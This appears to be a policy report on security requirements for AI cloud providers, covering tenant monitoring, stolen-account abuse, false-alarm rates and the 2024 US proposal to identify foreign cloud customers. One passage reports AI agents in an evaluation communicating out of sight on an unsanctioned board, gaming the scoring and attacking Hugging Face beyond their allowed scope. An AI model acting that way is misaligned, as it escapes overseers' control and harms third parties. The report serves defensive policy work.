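# Security baselines for AI cloud providers: detecting malicious customers, hardening infrastructure, and license conditions

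## What a cloud provider can see and control

An AI cloud provider rents out accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers, called tenants, connect over the internet and run their own software on the chips. This arrangement is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies computers, storage and networks, and the customer decides what to do with them. Many AI developers rent because data centers full of accelerators are so expensive to build. Thieves, attackers and companies legally barred from owning the chips can try to rent them too.

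Governments have therefore begun to treat providers as a point of control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records of who uses how much computing power, verifying what customers report, and cutting off customers who break the rules. A regulator can turn these roles into a baseline, the minimum set of security practices it expects of every provider in a class. It can also write them into a license condition, a duty an operator must meet to receive or keep a government authorization. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive technology, issues many of the authorizations that matter for accelerators, because US export law still applies to advanced chips when they are abroad.

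Either kind of duty fails if it requires something the provider cannot see or control. What a provider can see and control depends largely on how it rents out its machines.

### Forms of rental

Cloud providers commonly divide a physical server into virtual machines. Software called a hypervisor gives each customer what looks like a complete computer with its own operating system, while the provider keeps control of the hardware. Containers are lighter packages of software that share one operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that platforms that separate customers' work by containers alone were much less secure than platforms that put every container inside a virtual machine.

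Large AI customers usually want whole servers. Many rent "bare metal", a physical server with no hypervisor between the tenant and the hardware, and they often have root access, which is full administrative control of the operating system. But two providers, Nebius and Crusoe, run a virtual machine even when one customer rents the whole server, because it simplifies storage and network isolation, according to *CoreWeave*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel of the largest company in this market.

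A cluster is a group of servers joined by a fast network, and a customer can reserve a cluster for months or years. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives the most common sizes as 256 to 2,048 GPUs. CoreWeave rarely accepts short rentals, which probably makes its customers easier to vet than those of a service that rents single GPUs on demand.

Some sellers own no chips. Patel and Nishball describe brokers, platforms and aggregators that match GPU owners with renters and take a cut. The big clouds also buy from smaller ones. Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on rented GPUs in 2024, and Google later agreed to use CoreWeave's machines to supply OpenAI. So the company that signs the contract is not always the one that runs the software. Nanos and colleagues could see "tenants of tenants", the customers of resellers, on one provider's misconfigured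 monitoring dashboard.

### Who holds which controls

The large general clouds, or hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They sell many kinds of computing and have long experience with security. Neoclouds are newer, usually smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators. The best known are CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, notes that neoclouds have yet to build a long record of security and reliability.

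Analysys Mason's *GPUaaS revenue will quadruple in the next 5 years* reports that most neoclouds place their chips in leased space. CoreWeave, for example, has taken two 15-year leases from one landlord, Applied Digital. Creative Strategies' *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* distinguishes CoreWeave, which owns the GPUs and runs the software, from Core Scientific, which owns the land, power and cooling. The table shows the usual division of control, though contracts vary. Firmware is the low-level software stored in the hardware itself.

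| | Large general cloud | Neocloud in leased space | Landlord | Reseller without chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Checks its own customers | Checks its direct customers | Knows the neocloud, seldom the neocloud's tenants | May be the only party that deals with the final user |
| Networks | Runs them | Runs those of the cluster | Provides outside connections | Little or no control |
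| Firmware | Controls it | Controls it, if tenants cannot reach it | No control | No control |
| Physical access | Controls the site | Controls its own equipment, shares the site | Controls the building | No control |

Requiring Core Scientific to guard the doors and log visitors would make sense, but requiring it to identify AI developers would achieve little because its customer is a cloud company.

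The provider and the customer also divide responsibility for security. As Heim and colleagues describe it, the provider guards the premises, updates firmware, disposes of old hardware safely, runs firewalls and keeps customers isolated from one another. The customer protects its own data, trains its staff and decides which of them may log in. If both do this well, Heim and colleagues expect the customer to withstand most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

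### Five layers of visibility

*Identity and payment.* Providers collect names, billing addresses, card and bank details, IP addresses, device identifiers and sometimes government identity documents. Customers can fake much of this. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring identity checks for foreign customers, but stricter paperwork alone does not expose a well-made front company. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks carry out, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's ultimate owner.

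*Orders and billing.* These records are much harder to falsify, because the provider assigns the machines and counts the hours itself. An order shows the model and number of chips, which is enough to judge how powerful the rented cluster is. The US measure for a single chip is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A chip that peaks at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, close to Nvidia's H100, has a TPP of 16,000. If the same chip performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is still 16,000, so quoting speed on shorter numbers does not inflate the score. If different bit lengths give different results, the chip's TPP is the highest of them.

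Providers charge by the chip-hour, so their billing records also show how long a tenant used its chips. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that chip-hours can be converted into a total number of operations. A tenant that holds 1,024 of the chips just described for 30 days uses 737,280 chip-hours, or about 2.65 billion chip-seconds. At peak speed on 16-bit numbers, that is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Real workloads run below peak speed, so this figure is an upper limit on what the tenant can have computed with that cluster. The provider can calculate it without inspecting the tenant's software.

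A GPU cluster has three networks, as Patel and Nishball explain. The frontend network connects servers to the internet and to storage. The backend network carries the heavy traffic between GPUs working on the same task. A separate management network lets the provider monitor servers and reinstall their operating systems. The provider can measure how much traffic passes between which machines, even when encryption hides its contents. Large training jobs need high bandwidth between servers, so heavy traffic between servers can be a sign of one.

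*Hardware telemetry.* Telemetry is data that machines report about their own operation, such as temperature, power draw and how busy each chip is. Six commercial providers, large and small, told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often collect such data already to keep their services running well. Retention periods vary. The reference design in Nvidia's *Telemetry and Observability* keeps detailed records for one or two weeks and an archive for months to years, with labels that let the provider trace each record to a tenant. Crusoe's *VM Telemetry* lists a retention period of seven days for the system logs of its virtual machines. An investigator who arrives a month after an attack would find far more data under Nvidia's design.

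*Customer content.* Providers design their services so that they cannot routinely inspect or keep customers' code, training data and models, and customers pay for that privacy. A provider may know that a tenant ran 1,000 accelerators at a steady load for a month but not whether the result was a model of protein structures or one for writing fraudulent emails. Attestation, cryptographic evidence of the hardware, firmware and software that a machine is running, might one day let customers prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest. Brackett wrote in December 2025 that the specialized equipment for this was neither widely available nor cost-effective.

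### What bare metal hides

On a virtual machine, the provider can observe the tenant through the hypervisor, which runs beneath everything the tenant does. On bare metal, the provider loses that view. Heim and colleagues write that this makes it difficult to measure how busy the chip's cores and memory are, and to read the counters that record operations by numerical precision. The provider usually gets these readings from software on the server itself. Nvidia's monitoring service for GPU fleets, for example, relies on an agent, a small program on each host. A tenant with root access could in principle switch such a program off or feed it false numbers.

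The provider can still see a customer's orders, hours of use, network traffic and power draw. Google Cloud's *Monitoring in a Bare Metal Solution environment* lists processor use, network bandwidth, dropped packets and errors among the measurements Google takes, partly through hardware management messages. Each server's main board also has a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which reports power and temperature over the management network regardless of what the tenant has installed.

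This holds only if the tenant cannot tamper with the controller, and some neoclouds give customers direct access to it. CoreWeave blocks the path from the tenant's operating system to the controller. It also puts a network card with its own processor in every server, to enforce the boundary between tenants from outside the rented system, and starts each server from a clean state before the next tenant arrives. In 2024 Patel and Nishball advised new neoclouds to leave out such cards, which are expensive, partly because bare-metal customers would not need the network virtualization that the cards perform. Leaving them out and choosing a cheaper processor and less memory cut the price of a server by about 5%, from $270,000 to $256,400. About a year later, their firm's review of CoreWeave treated the cards as the foundation of its isolation between tenants. A provider that omits the cards to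 save money can therefore lose one of its main controls over bare-metal tenants.

Honest customers also want to limit what a provider can see. Nanos and colleagues report that leading AI laboratories use bare-metal clusters and generally give the operator only read access to their systems, because a careless or compromised provider could expose their models. A customer hiding a crime has reason to choose bare metal too, so the choice is weak evidence of a customer's intentions.

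### Four kinds of malicious tenant

"Malicious tenant" covers four different problems, and one customer can present several of them at once.

- A tenant uses rented machines for crime or attack. Someone might rent accelerators under their own name to crack stolen passwords.
- A tenant uses a stolen or false identity. A thief might find a company's login keys and mine cryptocurrency at its expense. Such thefts can be quick: Brackett cites a test by the firm Orca Security in which attackers used AWS keys within two minutes of their exposure on the code-sharing site GitHub.
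- The law bars a tenant from using the machines. A Chinese company might rent, in a third country, chips that it may not import. A BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS (2026) describes the aim as stopping remote access from undoing its controls on physical shipments.
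- A tenant attacks the provider or its other customers. Nanos and colleagues showed with two accounts of their own that one customer of a neocloud could run commands on another's machines.

An attacker can be an AI agent. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's research systems planted malicious files on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and gained administrator rights on several of its clusters within about two days. An identity check would probably not have raised suspicion, because it would have found a well-known company.

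That case shows why detecting bad tenants and hardening the infrastructure are separate tasks. Hardening means building and maintaining the servers, networks and firmware so that attacks on them by any tenant fail. It does not stop a customer cracking passwords or a barred company, because their rented machines are working as the provider intended. To catch them, the provider has to notice signs such as a false document, an odd payment, an unusual load or a complaint from a victim. Stolen accounts fall between the two tasks, since the customer's own login security can prevent the theft and the provider's monitoring can limit the damage.

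### Tests of a reasonable requirement

Five tests seem appropriate for any practice a government wants to impose on cloud providers, given what providers can see and control and what others have proposed for them.

- It answers a named threat. "Monitor customers" is too vague, since the records that expose a front company differ from those that expose an attack on a neighboring tenant.
- Competent providers already do it. Heim and colleagues want mandatory security measures to take account of existing industry practice, which also gives some evidence that a measure works outside a laboratory.
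- The provider controls what the rule demands. A landlord cannot vouch for firmware, and a bare-metal host may be unable to supply readings from inside the tenant's system.
- An outsider can check it. Egan and Heim ask for requirements that are feasible, enforceable and hard to evade, and Brackett prefers criteria that verifiably improve security to rules about a provider's nationality or location. Some checks are cheap: Nanos and colleagues publish a tool that compares the software on a rented cluster with the minimum safe versions in a few minutes. To learn how a provider had designed its networks and firmware management, they had to interview the provider and its customers.
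- Its cost and intrusion are in proportion to the risk. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activity, continuous monitoring for riskier activity, and exemptions for small customers. They also warn that heavy duties could drive out small providers and leave the market to the hyperscalers.

If Heim and colleagues are right that today's good practice will not stop a determined state, a baseline drawn only from that practice will not protect against this most serious threat. A regulator that wants such protection has to require more than the industry now does, and it then needs a stronger case that the measure is feasible and worth its cost. That case matters especially when the measure is a license condition, because an operator that cannot comply may lose its chips.

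## Stolen accounts and rented attack servers

When a criminal uses a stolen login or a false name, the customer records may look legitimate, so the provider has to detect the abuse mainly from activity on the account.

### Mining on stolen AWS accounts

Cryptocurrency miners run long calculations for a chance to earn new coins. This is seldom profitable at cloud prices, but a thief who bills the computing to someone else keeps whatever the machines earn.

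AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025. The intruder had working credentials with near-administrator privileges for several customers' accounts, and exploited no flaw in AWS's services. The intruder first checked each account's quota, the maximum number of machines it may run, and tested whether the credentials allowed new launches. Cryptocurrency miners were running within 10 minutes of first access.

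The intruder then set up 14 groups of servers that would grow automatically, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. Some groups requested servers with GPUs or other machine-learning chips. At their maximum size, the groups would have totaled 13,986 machines, but the victims' quotas were lower. When the groups reached those limits, the intruder launched more servers directly to use up any remaining quota.

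The intruder made the clean-up harder by switching on a setting that protects servers from accidental deletion, which victims had to switch off before they could delete the servers. The intruder also created a new user with permission to send email, apparently for phishing. Replacing only the stolen credentials would have left that user in place.

AWS's detection service, GuardDuty, detected credentials being used from an unfamiliar network and location, requests that were unusual for the account, and traffic to known mining addresses. AWS engineers noticed the same pattern in several accounts and warned the customers. Docker Hub, a public software library, no longer offers the mining package, which users had downloaded more than 100,000 times. The victims had to do most of the remaining clean-up themselves, because AWS considers misuse of valid credentials the customer's responsibility.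 AWS described the campaign as ongoing when it published its report.

Intruders exploit software flaws as well as stolen or weak credentials. On Google Cloud, weak or absent credentials accounted for 47.1% of incidents in the first half of 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons*. In the second half they accounted for 27%, according to ISMS.online's *The path of least resistance*. Flaws in third-party software accounted for 44.5% in that half, a figure quoted in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026). These are shares of incidents, so credential theft may not have become rarer. But the figures suggest that a baseline limited to login security would miss many break-ins. An IaaS provider usually cannot patch software that a customer has installed, but it can watch for what intruders do next, however they got in.

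### Stolen access to AI models

The security firm Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for the theft of access to large language models. The thief usually takes a cloud login or an API key, a string of characters that an AI service uses to identify which account to charge. The thief may have little interest in the victim's data, because the access itself is worth money (Business Standard, 2026).

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims, including banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies, lost more than $100,000 in a single day. At $100,000 a day, each hour of delay in stopping the misuse costs the victim about $4,200. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026)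 reports the highest losses of the three.

Some thieves resell stolen access. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, set up decoy AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They traced a supply chain for finding exposed systems, testing whether the access worked, and selling it. When access is resold, the provider receives many strangers' requests under one account. This traffic looks much like that of an honest company whose app passes on its users' questions.

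Mining and LLMjacking can also overlap. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) describes intruders who took over AI gateways, the servers through which companies send requests to AI models, and used them to mine cryptocurrency.

### Microsoft against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using API keys belonging to several of its corporate customers to generate images that its rules prohibit. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group behind this made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. The group allegedly used Azure OpenAI Service, which gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's models.

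Microsoft named the group Storm-2139, and its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted them and supplied them to others, often at several price levels. The traffic crossed several companies' systems, so probably no single company could see the whole operation. According to the complaint, the group's relay sent requests through the network company Cloudflare and saved the images on a computer at an AWS address in Virginia, and one defendant's version worked with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

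Microsoft sued on December 19, 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024), nearly five months after the discovery. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. When the court unsealed the filings in January, members began to blame one another, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. One sender claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Some members also posted the lawyers' personal details online.

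On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two more in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The lawsuit disrupted the group and exposed some of its members, but a provider losing $100,000 a day needs a much faster response.

Microsoft also had an advantage over an IaaS provider because it runs the models itself, stores prompts and results for up to 30 days unless an approved customer has opted out, and lets authorized employees read what its software flags. Content checks can still miss intruders. The complaint lists three users who got in unlawfully but did not appear to make anything that broke the content rules, so Microsoft would have had to find them by other means, such as through the stolen keys.

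### Servers rented for attacks

Hackers also send attacks through ordinary virtual servers they rent, so that foreign traffic appears to come from inside the victim's country. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), a report that Microsoft partly funded, describes attackers who open accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. Resellers add further layers between the attacker and the company that owns the servers.

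A member of the authors' working group, mainly cloud providers, said that attackers now spread their work over several clouds and that the workloads are "very light and hard to detect". A server that only relays traffic doesn't need a GPU or other accelerator, so a rule that covers only large amounts of AI computing power would miss most of these servers, and measuring GPU use would not reveal them.

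### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

At sign-up, providers check whether a customer's details fit together. Kelly and Saade report that if they don't, a provider may ask the customer to turn off any software that hides their location, to show an identity document to a camera or, rarely, to go through full verification by an outside firm. AI-generated documents and video increasingly defeat these checks. The legal site internetcases reports that Microsoft has accused two defendants of creating more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to obtain certificates that made malware look legitimate. A genuine new AI startup can also look suspicious, because its web domain may be a week old, its founders may be traveling, and its first payment may come from a personal card.

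Sudden requests for a larger quota and bursts of new servers are also warning signs. AWS suggests that customers watch for test launches if their own staff do not normally make them. But lawful AI work often involves sudden increases in demand. A startup that has just raised money may want hundreds of GPUs in its second week, and a university group may want them just before a conference deadline. On AI services, a company's use jumps in the same way whether its app has suddenly become popular or its key has been stolen.

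An unusual region can be a country that is new for the account's logins or a data center region where the customer has never started servers before. Legitimate AI developers do both, because they rent GPUs wherever they can find them and their staff may work from several countries. A new region is probably stronger evidence of a stolen account when the account has behaved the same way for years and several other things change on the same day.

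Contact with a mining pool is a much more specific sign. A pool coordinates many miners and divides their earnings, and training an AI model gives no reason to connect to one. Some customers do have legitimate reasons, mainly security researchers, who run captured malware to study it, and companies that work with cryptocurrency. AWS also warns that lists of pool addresses go out of date. According to *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Google Cloud does not inspect the processes inside customers' virtual machines. It infers mining from unusual processor and memory use and from the rapid creation of machines. These signs are more ambiguous than contact with a pool, because an AI training run can also keep a large cluster busy day and night.

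A server that tries to connect to thousands of outside machines may be scanning for weaknesses, and one that tries many passwords on the same machine is probably attacking it. But a lawful AI developer may also connect to thousands of machines, either to collect web pages for training data or to run AI agents that visit sites for their users. A security firm may be testing a client's systems with permission. The provider cannot tell from the traffic whether permission was given, so it has to ask the customer.

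Victims usually complain after the harm has started, but the provider can still learn from their complaints what its customer's traffic did to the systems that received it. A complaint doesn't prove that the customer is malicious. Website owners also complain about lawful crawlers that overload their sites, and when an account has been hijacked, the customer named in the complaint is innocent. Kelly and Saade list an abuse report from a trusted third party among the reasons to re-examine an account.

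### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- True alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- False alarms: 1% of 99,900 = 999
- Share of alarms that are right: 95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

If the provider automatically suspended every flagged account, it would cut off more than ten lawful customers for each malicious one, and five malicious accounts would remain active.

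A better detector helps, but the improvement has to be large. A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of lawful accounts would still raise about 100 false alarms, and just under half of its alarms would be right. For nine in ten alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one lawful account in 9,500.

The provider could also wait for a second sign. Suppose that sign appears in 80% of the malicious accounts that the detector flagged and only 2% of the lawful ones it flagged. That leaves 76 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so 79% of the alarms are correct, but 24 of the 100 malicious accounts escape. The true figure for lawful accounts may also be higher than 2%, because the signs tend to occur together. A young, fast-growing company abroad could show three or four of them without doing anything wrong.

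Alarms are also more reliable in groups where malicious accounts are concentrated. If 80 of the 100 malicious accounts were among the 10,000 newest, the original detector would raise 76 true and 99 false alarms in that group, so 43% of its alarms there would be correct. This supports Kelly and Saade's advice to give new accounts extra scrutiny. Extra scrutiny of new accounts does little against hijacking, since a stolen account may be years old and have a perfect payment record. Kelly and Saade also recommend a closer look at accounts that have been inactive for a long time, which would catch some stolen accounts.

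The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. An unnecessary email does almost no harm, but a one-day suspension of a lawful tenant with 1,024 accelerators wastes 24,576 chip-hours and may take a product offline for the tenant's customers. A regulator should therefore be wary of requiring automatic suspension. It should also avoid judging providers only by how many malicious accounts they catch, because the easiest way to raise that number is to flag more accounts.

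Having people review all 1,094 alarms in the example would take 547 hours, at half an hour each. A large general cloud could manage that more easily than a small company with the same number of accounts. A neocloud with 50 customers on long contracts could simply phone them.

It is probably best for software to take small, reversible steps immediately and for a person to decide on suspension, because intruders can act much faster than any reviewer but may remain active for days. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion in 2026 that made 56 requests to AWS in 141 milliseconds. The intrusion involved four accounts and lasted 16 days, so a person who looked at it within a few hours could still have prevented most of it.

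### Responses short of suspension

Quotas limit an attacker even before anyone detects the attack. In the AWS mining campaign, they capped the number of machines the intruder could start. A provider can give new accounts a low quota and raise it as they build up a payment history, or sooner if they pay in advance or pass further checks. Someone who can open hundreds of accounts can get around a low quota. At eight GPUs each, 580 accounts could still hold 4,640 GPUs, so the provider also needs to link accounts that share a device, a payment card or other details. Quotas offer less protection when a thief takes over a large established customer's account, because its limit is already high.

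Mitchell reports that Google Cloud works with public code-hosting sites to find exposed credentials before thieves use them. The obvious response to a stolen key is to revoke it, but after a break-in someone must also remove any users the intruder added. Revoking a key can stop the customer's own software if it relies on the same key, so the provider needs an up-to-date contact. An email to the account's usual address may not be enough, because the intruder may be reading it.

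When Google Cloud suspects mining or AI misuse, it throttles (slows) the traffic linked to the abuse and lets the customer's other work continue. The provider must be able to tell the two apart, which should be easier with requests to an AI model, because each request carries a key. On a bare-metal cluster, the provider may only be able to restrict the tenant's network connection.

Google Cloud suspends a project only when the platform's integrity or the customer's finances are at serious risk, and it has an appeals process. On Azure OpenAI Service, software flags harmful content and suspicious patterns, and authorized Microsoft employees may review what it flags and correct the classification. If they confirm enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspension. In severe or repeated cases, Microsoft may suspend the customer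 without that chance.

An IaaS provider could follow much the same order, with usage and network records instead of prompts. Preserving a suspended customer's data until the appeal is over would also make sense, because a customer who wins could then resume work, and investigators would still have the evidence if the suspicion was right.

### When the customer is who it claims to be

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had stolen OpenAI's account or invented a company. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued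 OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Heavy accelerator use and traffic to Hugging Face, where developers download models and data every day, are both normal for an AI laboratory. A cloud provider hosting such agents would therefore have had to detect them through unusual network behavior or a complaint from Hugging Face. It would then have needed a contact at the laboratory who could stop the agents at any hour, and a way to cut their outside connections without shutting down the laboratory's other work. Monitoring the largest and best-known customers less closely, as some providers may be tempted to do, would have reduced scrutiny of OpenAI.

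## The 2024 US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers. Hackers abandon these servers quickly, and if they rented through a foreign reseller, investigators may find no record of the renter's name. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records about them and sometimes refuse to serve them.

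The department took three years to do so. Meanwhile, in October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for reports when foreigners use US clouds to train large AI models, and for identity checks by foreign companies that resell US cloud services. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both orders in one proposed rule, which has apparently never taken effect. The rule offered providers an unusual choice between checking the identity of every foreign customer and trying to persuade the government that they were good enough at catching abuse to deserve an exemption.

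### Identifying the customer

Under the default option, a provider would write and follow a customer identification program (CIP). Kelly and Saade, whose report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) responds to the proposal, distinguish a CIP, which mainly establishes who the customer is at the start, from banks' "know your customer" (KYC) duties, which continue for the life of an account.

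The duty would apply to any US person or company that offers IaaS, regardless of size. It would cover US resellers but not foreign subsidiaries of US providers. Free trials, virtual machines and bare-metal servers would all count as IaaS.

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect a name, an address, the locations where the customer would use the service, the means and source of payment, an email address and a telephone number. It would also record the IP addresses from which the customer manages the account. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. The provider would then verify the customer's identity with documents, other evidence or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used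 it.

People can hide behind a company, so the provider would also have to identify a customer's beneficial owners, defined as individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise "substantial control" over it. If five foreign investors each own a fifth of a front company, none reaches 25%, and the provider would have to determine whether any of them has substantial control. BIS asked the public how to define that term.

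Each program would explain when the provider refuses or closes an account after a failed check, what the customer may do while checks continue, and how a wrongly rejected customer can object. Each year the provider would certify its program to BIS and list the foreign accounts it could not verify, with a closing date for each. BIS could require a copy of the program within ten days, assess the provider's compliance, and request an audit. Civil fines could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

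An inspector could check most of this from documents, which is an advantage in a license condition. But the documents would mainly show whether the provider had followed its own procedure, not whether the procedure had caught anyone.

### Resellers, special measures and training reports

A US provider would have to ensure that each foreign reseller of its services ran a CIP too. If it had evidence that a reseller was not doing so, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days, which could also cut off the reseller's lawful customers. Kelly and Saade point out that a reseller typically knows who its customers are but cannot see what they do on the machines, while the provider running the machines can see the activity but not who is behind it. They suggest that the provider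 could run an identification or abuse-detection program on its resellers' behalf.

The proposal would also let the secretary of commerce impose "special measures" that prohibit certain accounts or attach conditions to them. The secretary could apply a measure to a foreign person with a pattern of using US cloud services for attacks, or of supplying them to attackers. A measure could also cover a whole foreign jurisdiction with a significant number of such people. The secretary would first weigh the harm to legitimate business and to US providers' competitiveness. A measure would last up to 365 days unless the secretary extended it, and providers would not have to act on it for the first 180 days. An attacker who uses an account for a week would have left by then, so the power seems better suited to use against a hosting company that serves criminals for years.

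The AI part of the rule would have required a provider to report within 15 days whenever it knew that a foreign person's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and its owners and given the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, the type of accelerator and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which BIS could infer if a provider deliberately avoided learning the facts. In one of BIS's examples, a US company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in cloud credits. The US company would have had to report if it had reason to believe that the foreign company would use the credits to train such a model.

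BIS left the technical threshold for a "large" model to later notices. Without that threshold, even a provider that could reliably recognize training runs could not have known which ones to report.

### The exemption for deterrence programs

Section 7.306 contains the alternative. A provider that ran an approved Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP) would not need a CIP. The secretary could also exempt a provider's dealings with a particular foreign reseller if the reseller ran such a program. An ADP has to suit the size and complexity of the provider, and it must include reasonable procedures for the following:

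- *Identifying red flags.* A red flag is a pattern or activity that indicates possible malicious use. The provider draws up its own list from past incidents, known weaknesses, outside warnings and the ways in which customers open and use accounts. The rule's examples include suspicious identity evidence, unusual account activity and notices from victims, customers or the police.
- *Detecting them.* Where appropriate, providers should use methods that let them learn from each other's data without exposing customers.
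- *Responding.* The rule names nine possible responses. They include watching the account, contacting the customer, changing passwords, accepting only trusted forms of payment, suspending the account and telling law enforcement. A provider may also decide that no response is warranted.
- *Updating the program* as attackers' methods, detection tools, products and business partners change.
- *Running it.* The board or a senior manager approves the program and stays involved in it. The provider trains staff and supervises its resellers.

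To get the exemption, a provider would send BIS a written description of its program. The secretary would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, then judge whether the program was robust enough. Voluntarily giving investigators forensic information and joining a consortium of providers that analyzes abuse would each count in the provider's favor. An exempt provider would report to BIS every year, and the secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

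BIS did not say how good a program had to be. Some cloud companies in Kelly and Saade's working group had drafted a list of best practices, which Kelly and Saade edited and endorsed. The eight practices on the list overlap with much of section 7.306, but several are more specific.

| | Proposed section 7.306 | Kelly and Saade |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | No specific requirement | Prohibit malicious activity and state what the provider will do about it, including sharing account details with other providers |
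| Sign-up | Gives suspicious identity evidence as an example of a red flag | Score new accounts for fraud risk and check the riskier ones further before giving them machines |
| Payment | May limit an account to trusted methods | Refuse prepaid cards and cryptocurrency, unless they come through an accredited platform with its own financial KYC duties |
| Complaints | Gives notices from victims and others as examples of red flags | Give outsiders an easy way to report abuse, with a program for trusted reporters, and act promptly |
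| Response | Choose from nine options | Restrict new resources, ask for more proof or remove the machines involved |
| Resellers | Exercise "appropriate and effective oversight" | Monitor them, tell them about abusive customers and hold them accountable for repeated abuse |
| Government | Voluntary forensic help counts in favor | Have a policy for answering lawful requests for data |
| Other providers | Joining a consortium counts in favor | Share technical information through existing groups |
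| Management | Senior approval, staff training, regular updates | Set measures for reducing abuse and track results against them |

An inspector could test some of Kelly and Saade's practices directly, for instance by trying to pay with a prepaid card or by filing a complaint and timing the response. "Appropriate and effective oversight" of resellers is much harder to test. Neither list sets a deadline for answering complaints or a limit on wrongful suspensions, and a provider could formally satisfy both lists while catching very little abuse.

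The choice between a CIP and an ADP also matters because they catch different people. In the mining campaign on AWS, the thief used the accounts of genuine customers. A CIP would have confirmed the victims' identities and missed the thief, while an ADP that watched for unusual activity could have caught the theft. But a Chinese company that rents accelerators through a front company in a third country may never raise a red flag under an ADP, because it pays its bills, trains its model and attacks nobody. Only a check on who owns the customer is likely to expose it.

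The proposal partly allowed for this, because a provider with an ADP would still have had to report foreign training runs and name the customer and its owners. But that reporting requirement was based on Executive Order 14110, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. If BIS revived the rest of the rule today, it might not require an exempt provider to identify even its largest foreign customers. It would probably make more sense to require companies that rent out large accelerator clusters to have both programs.

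### Making the exemption usable

Kelly and Saade think that an ADP would do far more than a CIP to reduce attacks, and IST's comments to BIS recommended making the ADP the default. But they doubt that many providers would choose it as BIS designed it. BIS expected to give companies about a year to comply after publishing a final rule. If a provider worked on an ADP for eight months and BIS then rejected it, the provider would have about four months left to build a CIP. IST asked BIS to pause the compliance period during a good-faith application, so that a rejected provider would still have the full year.

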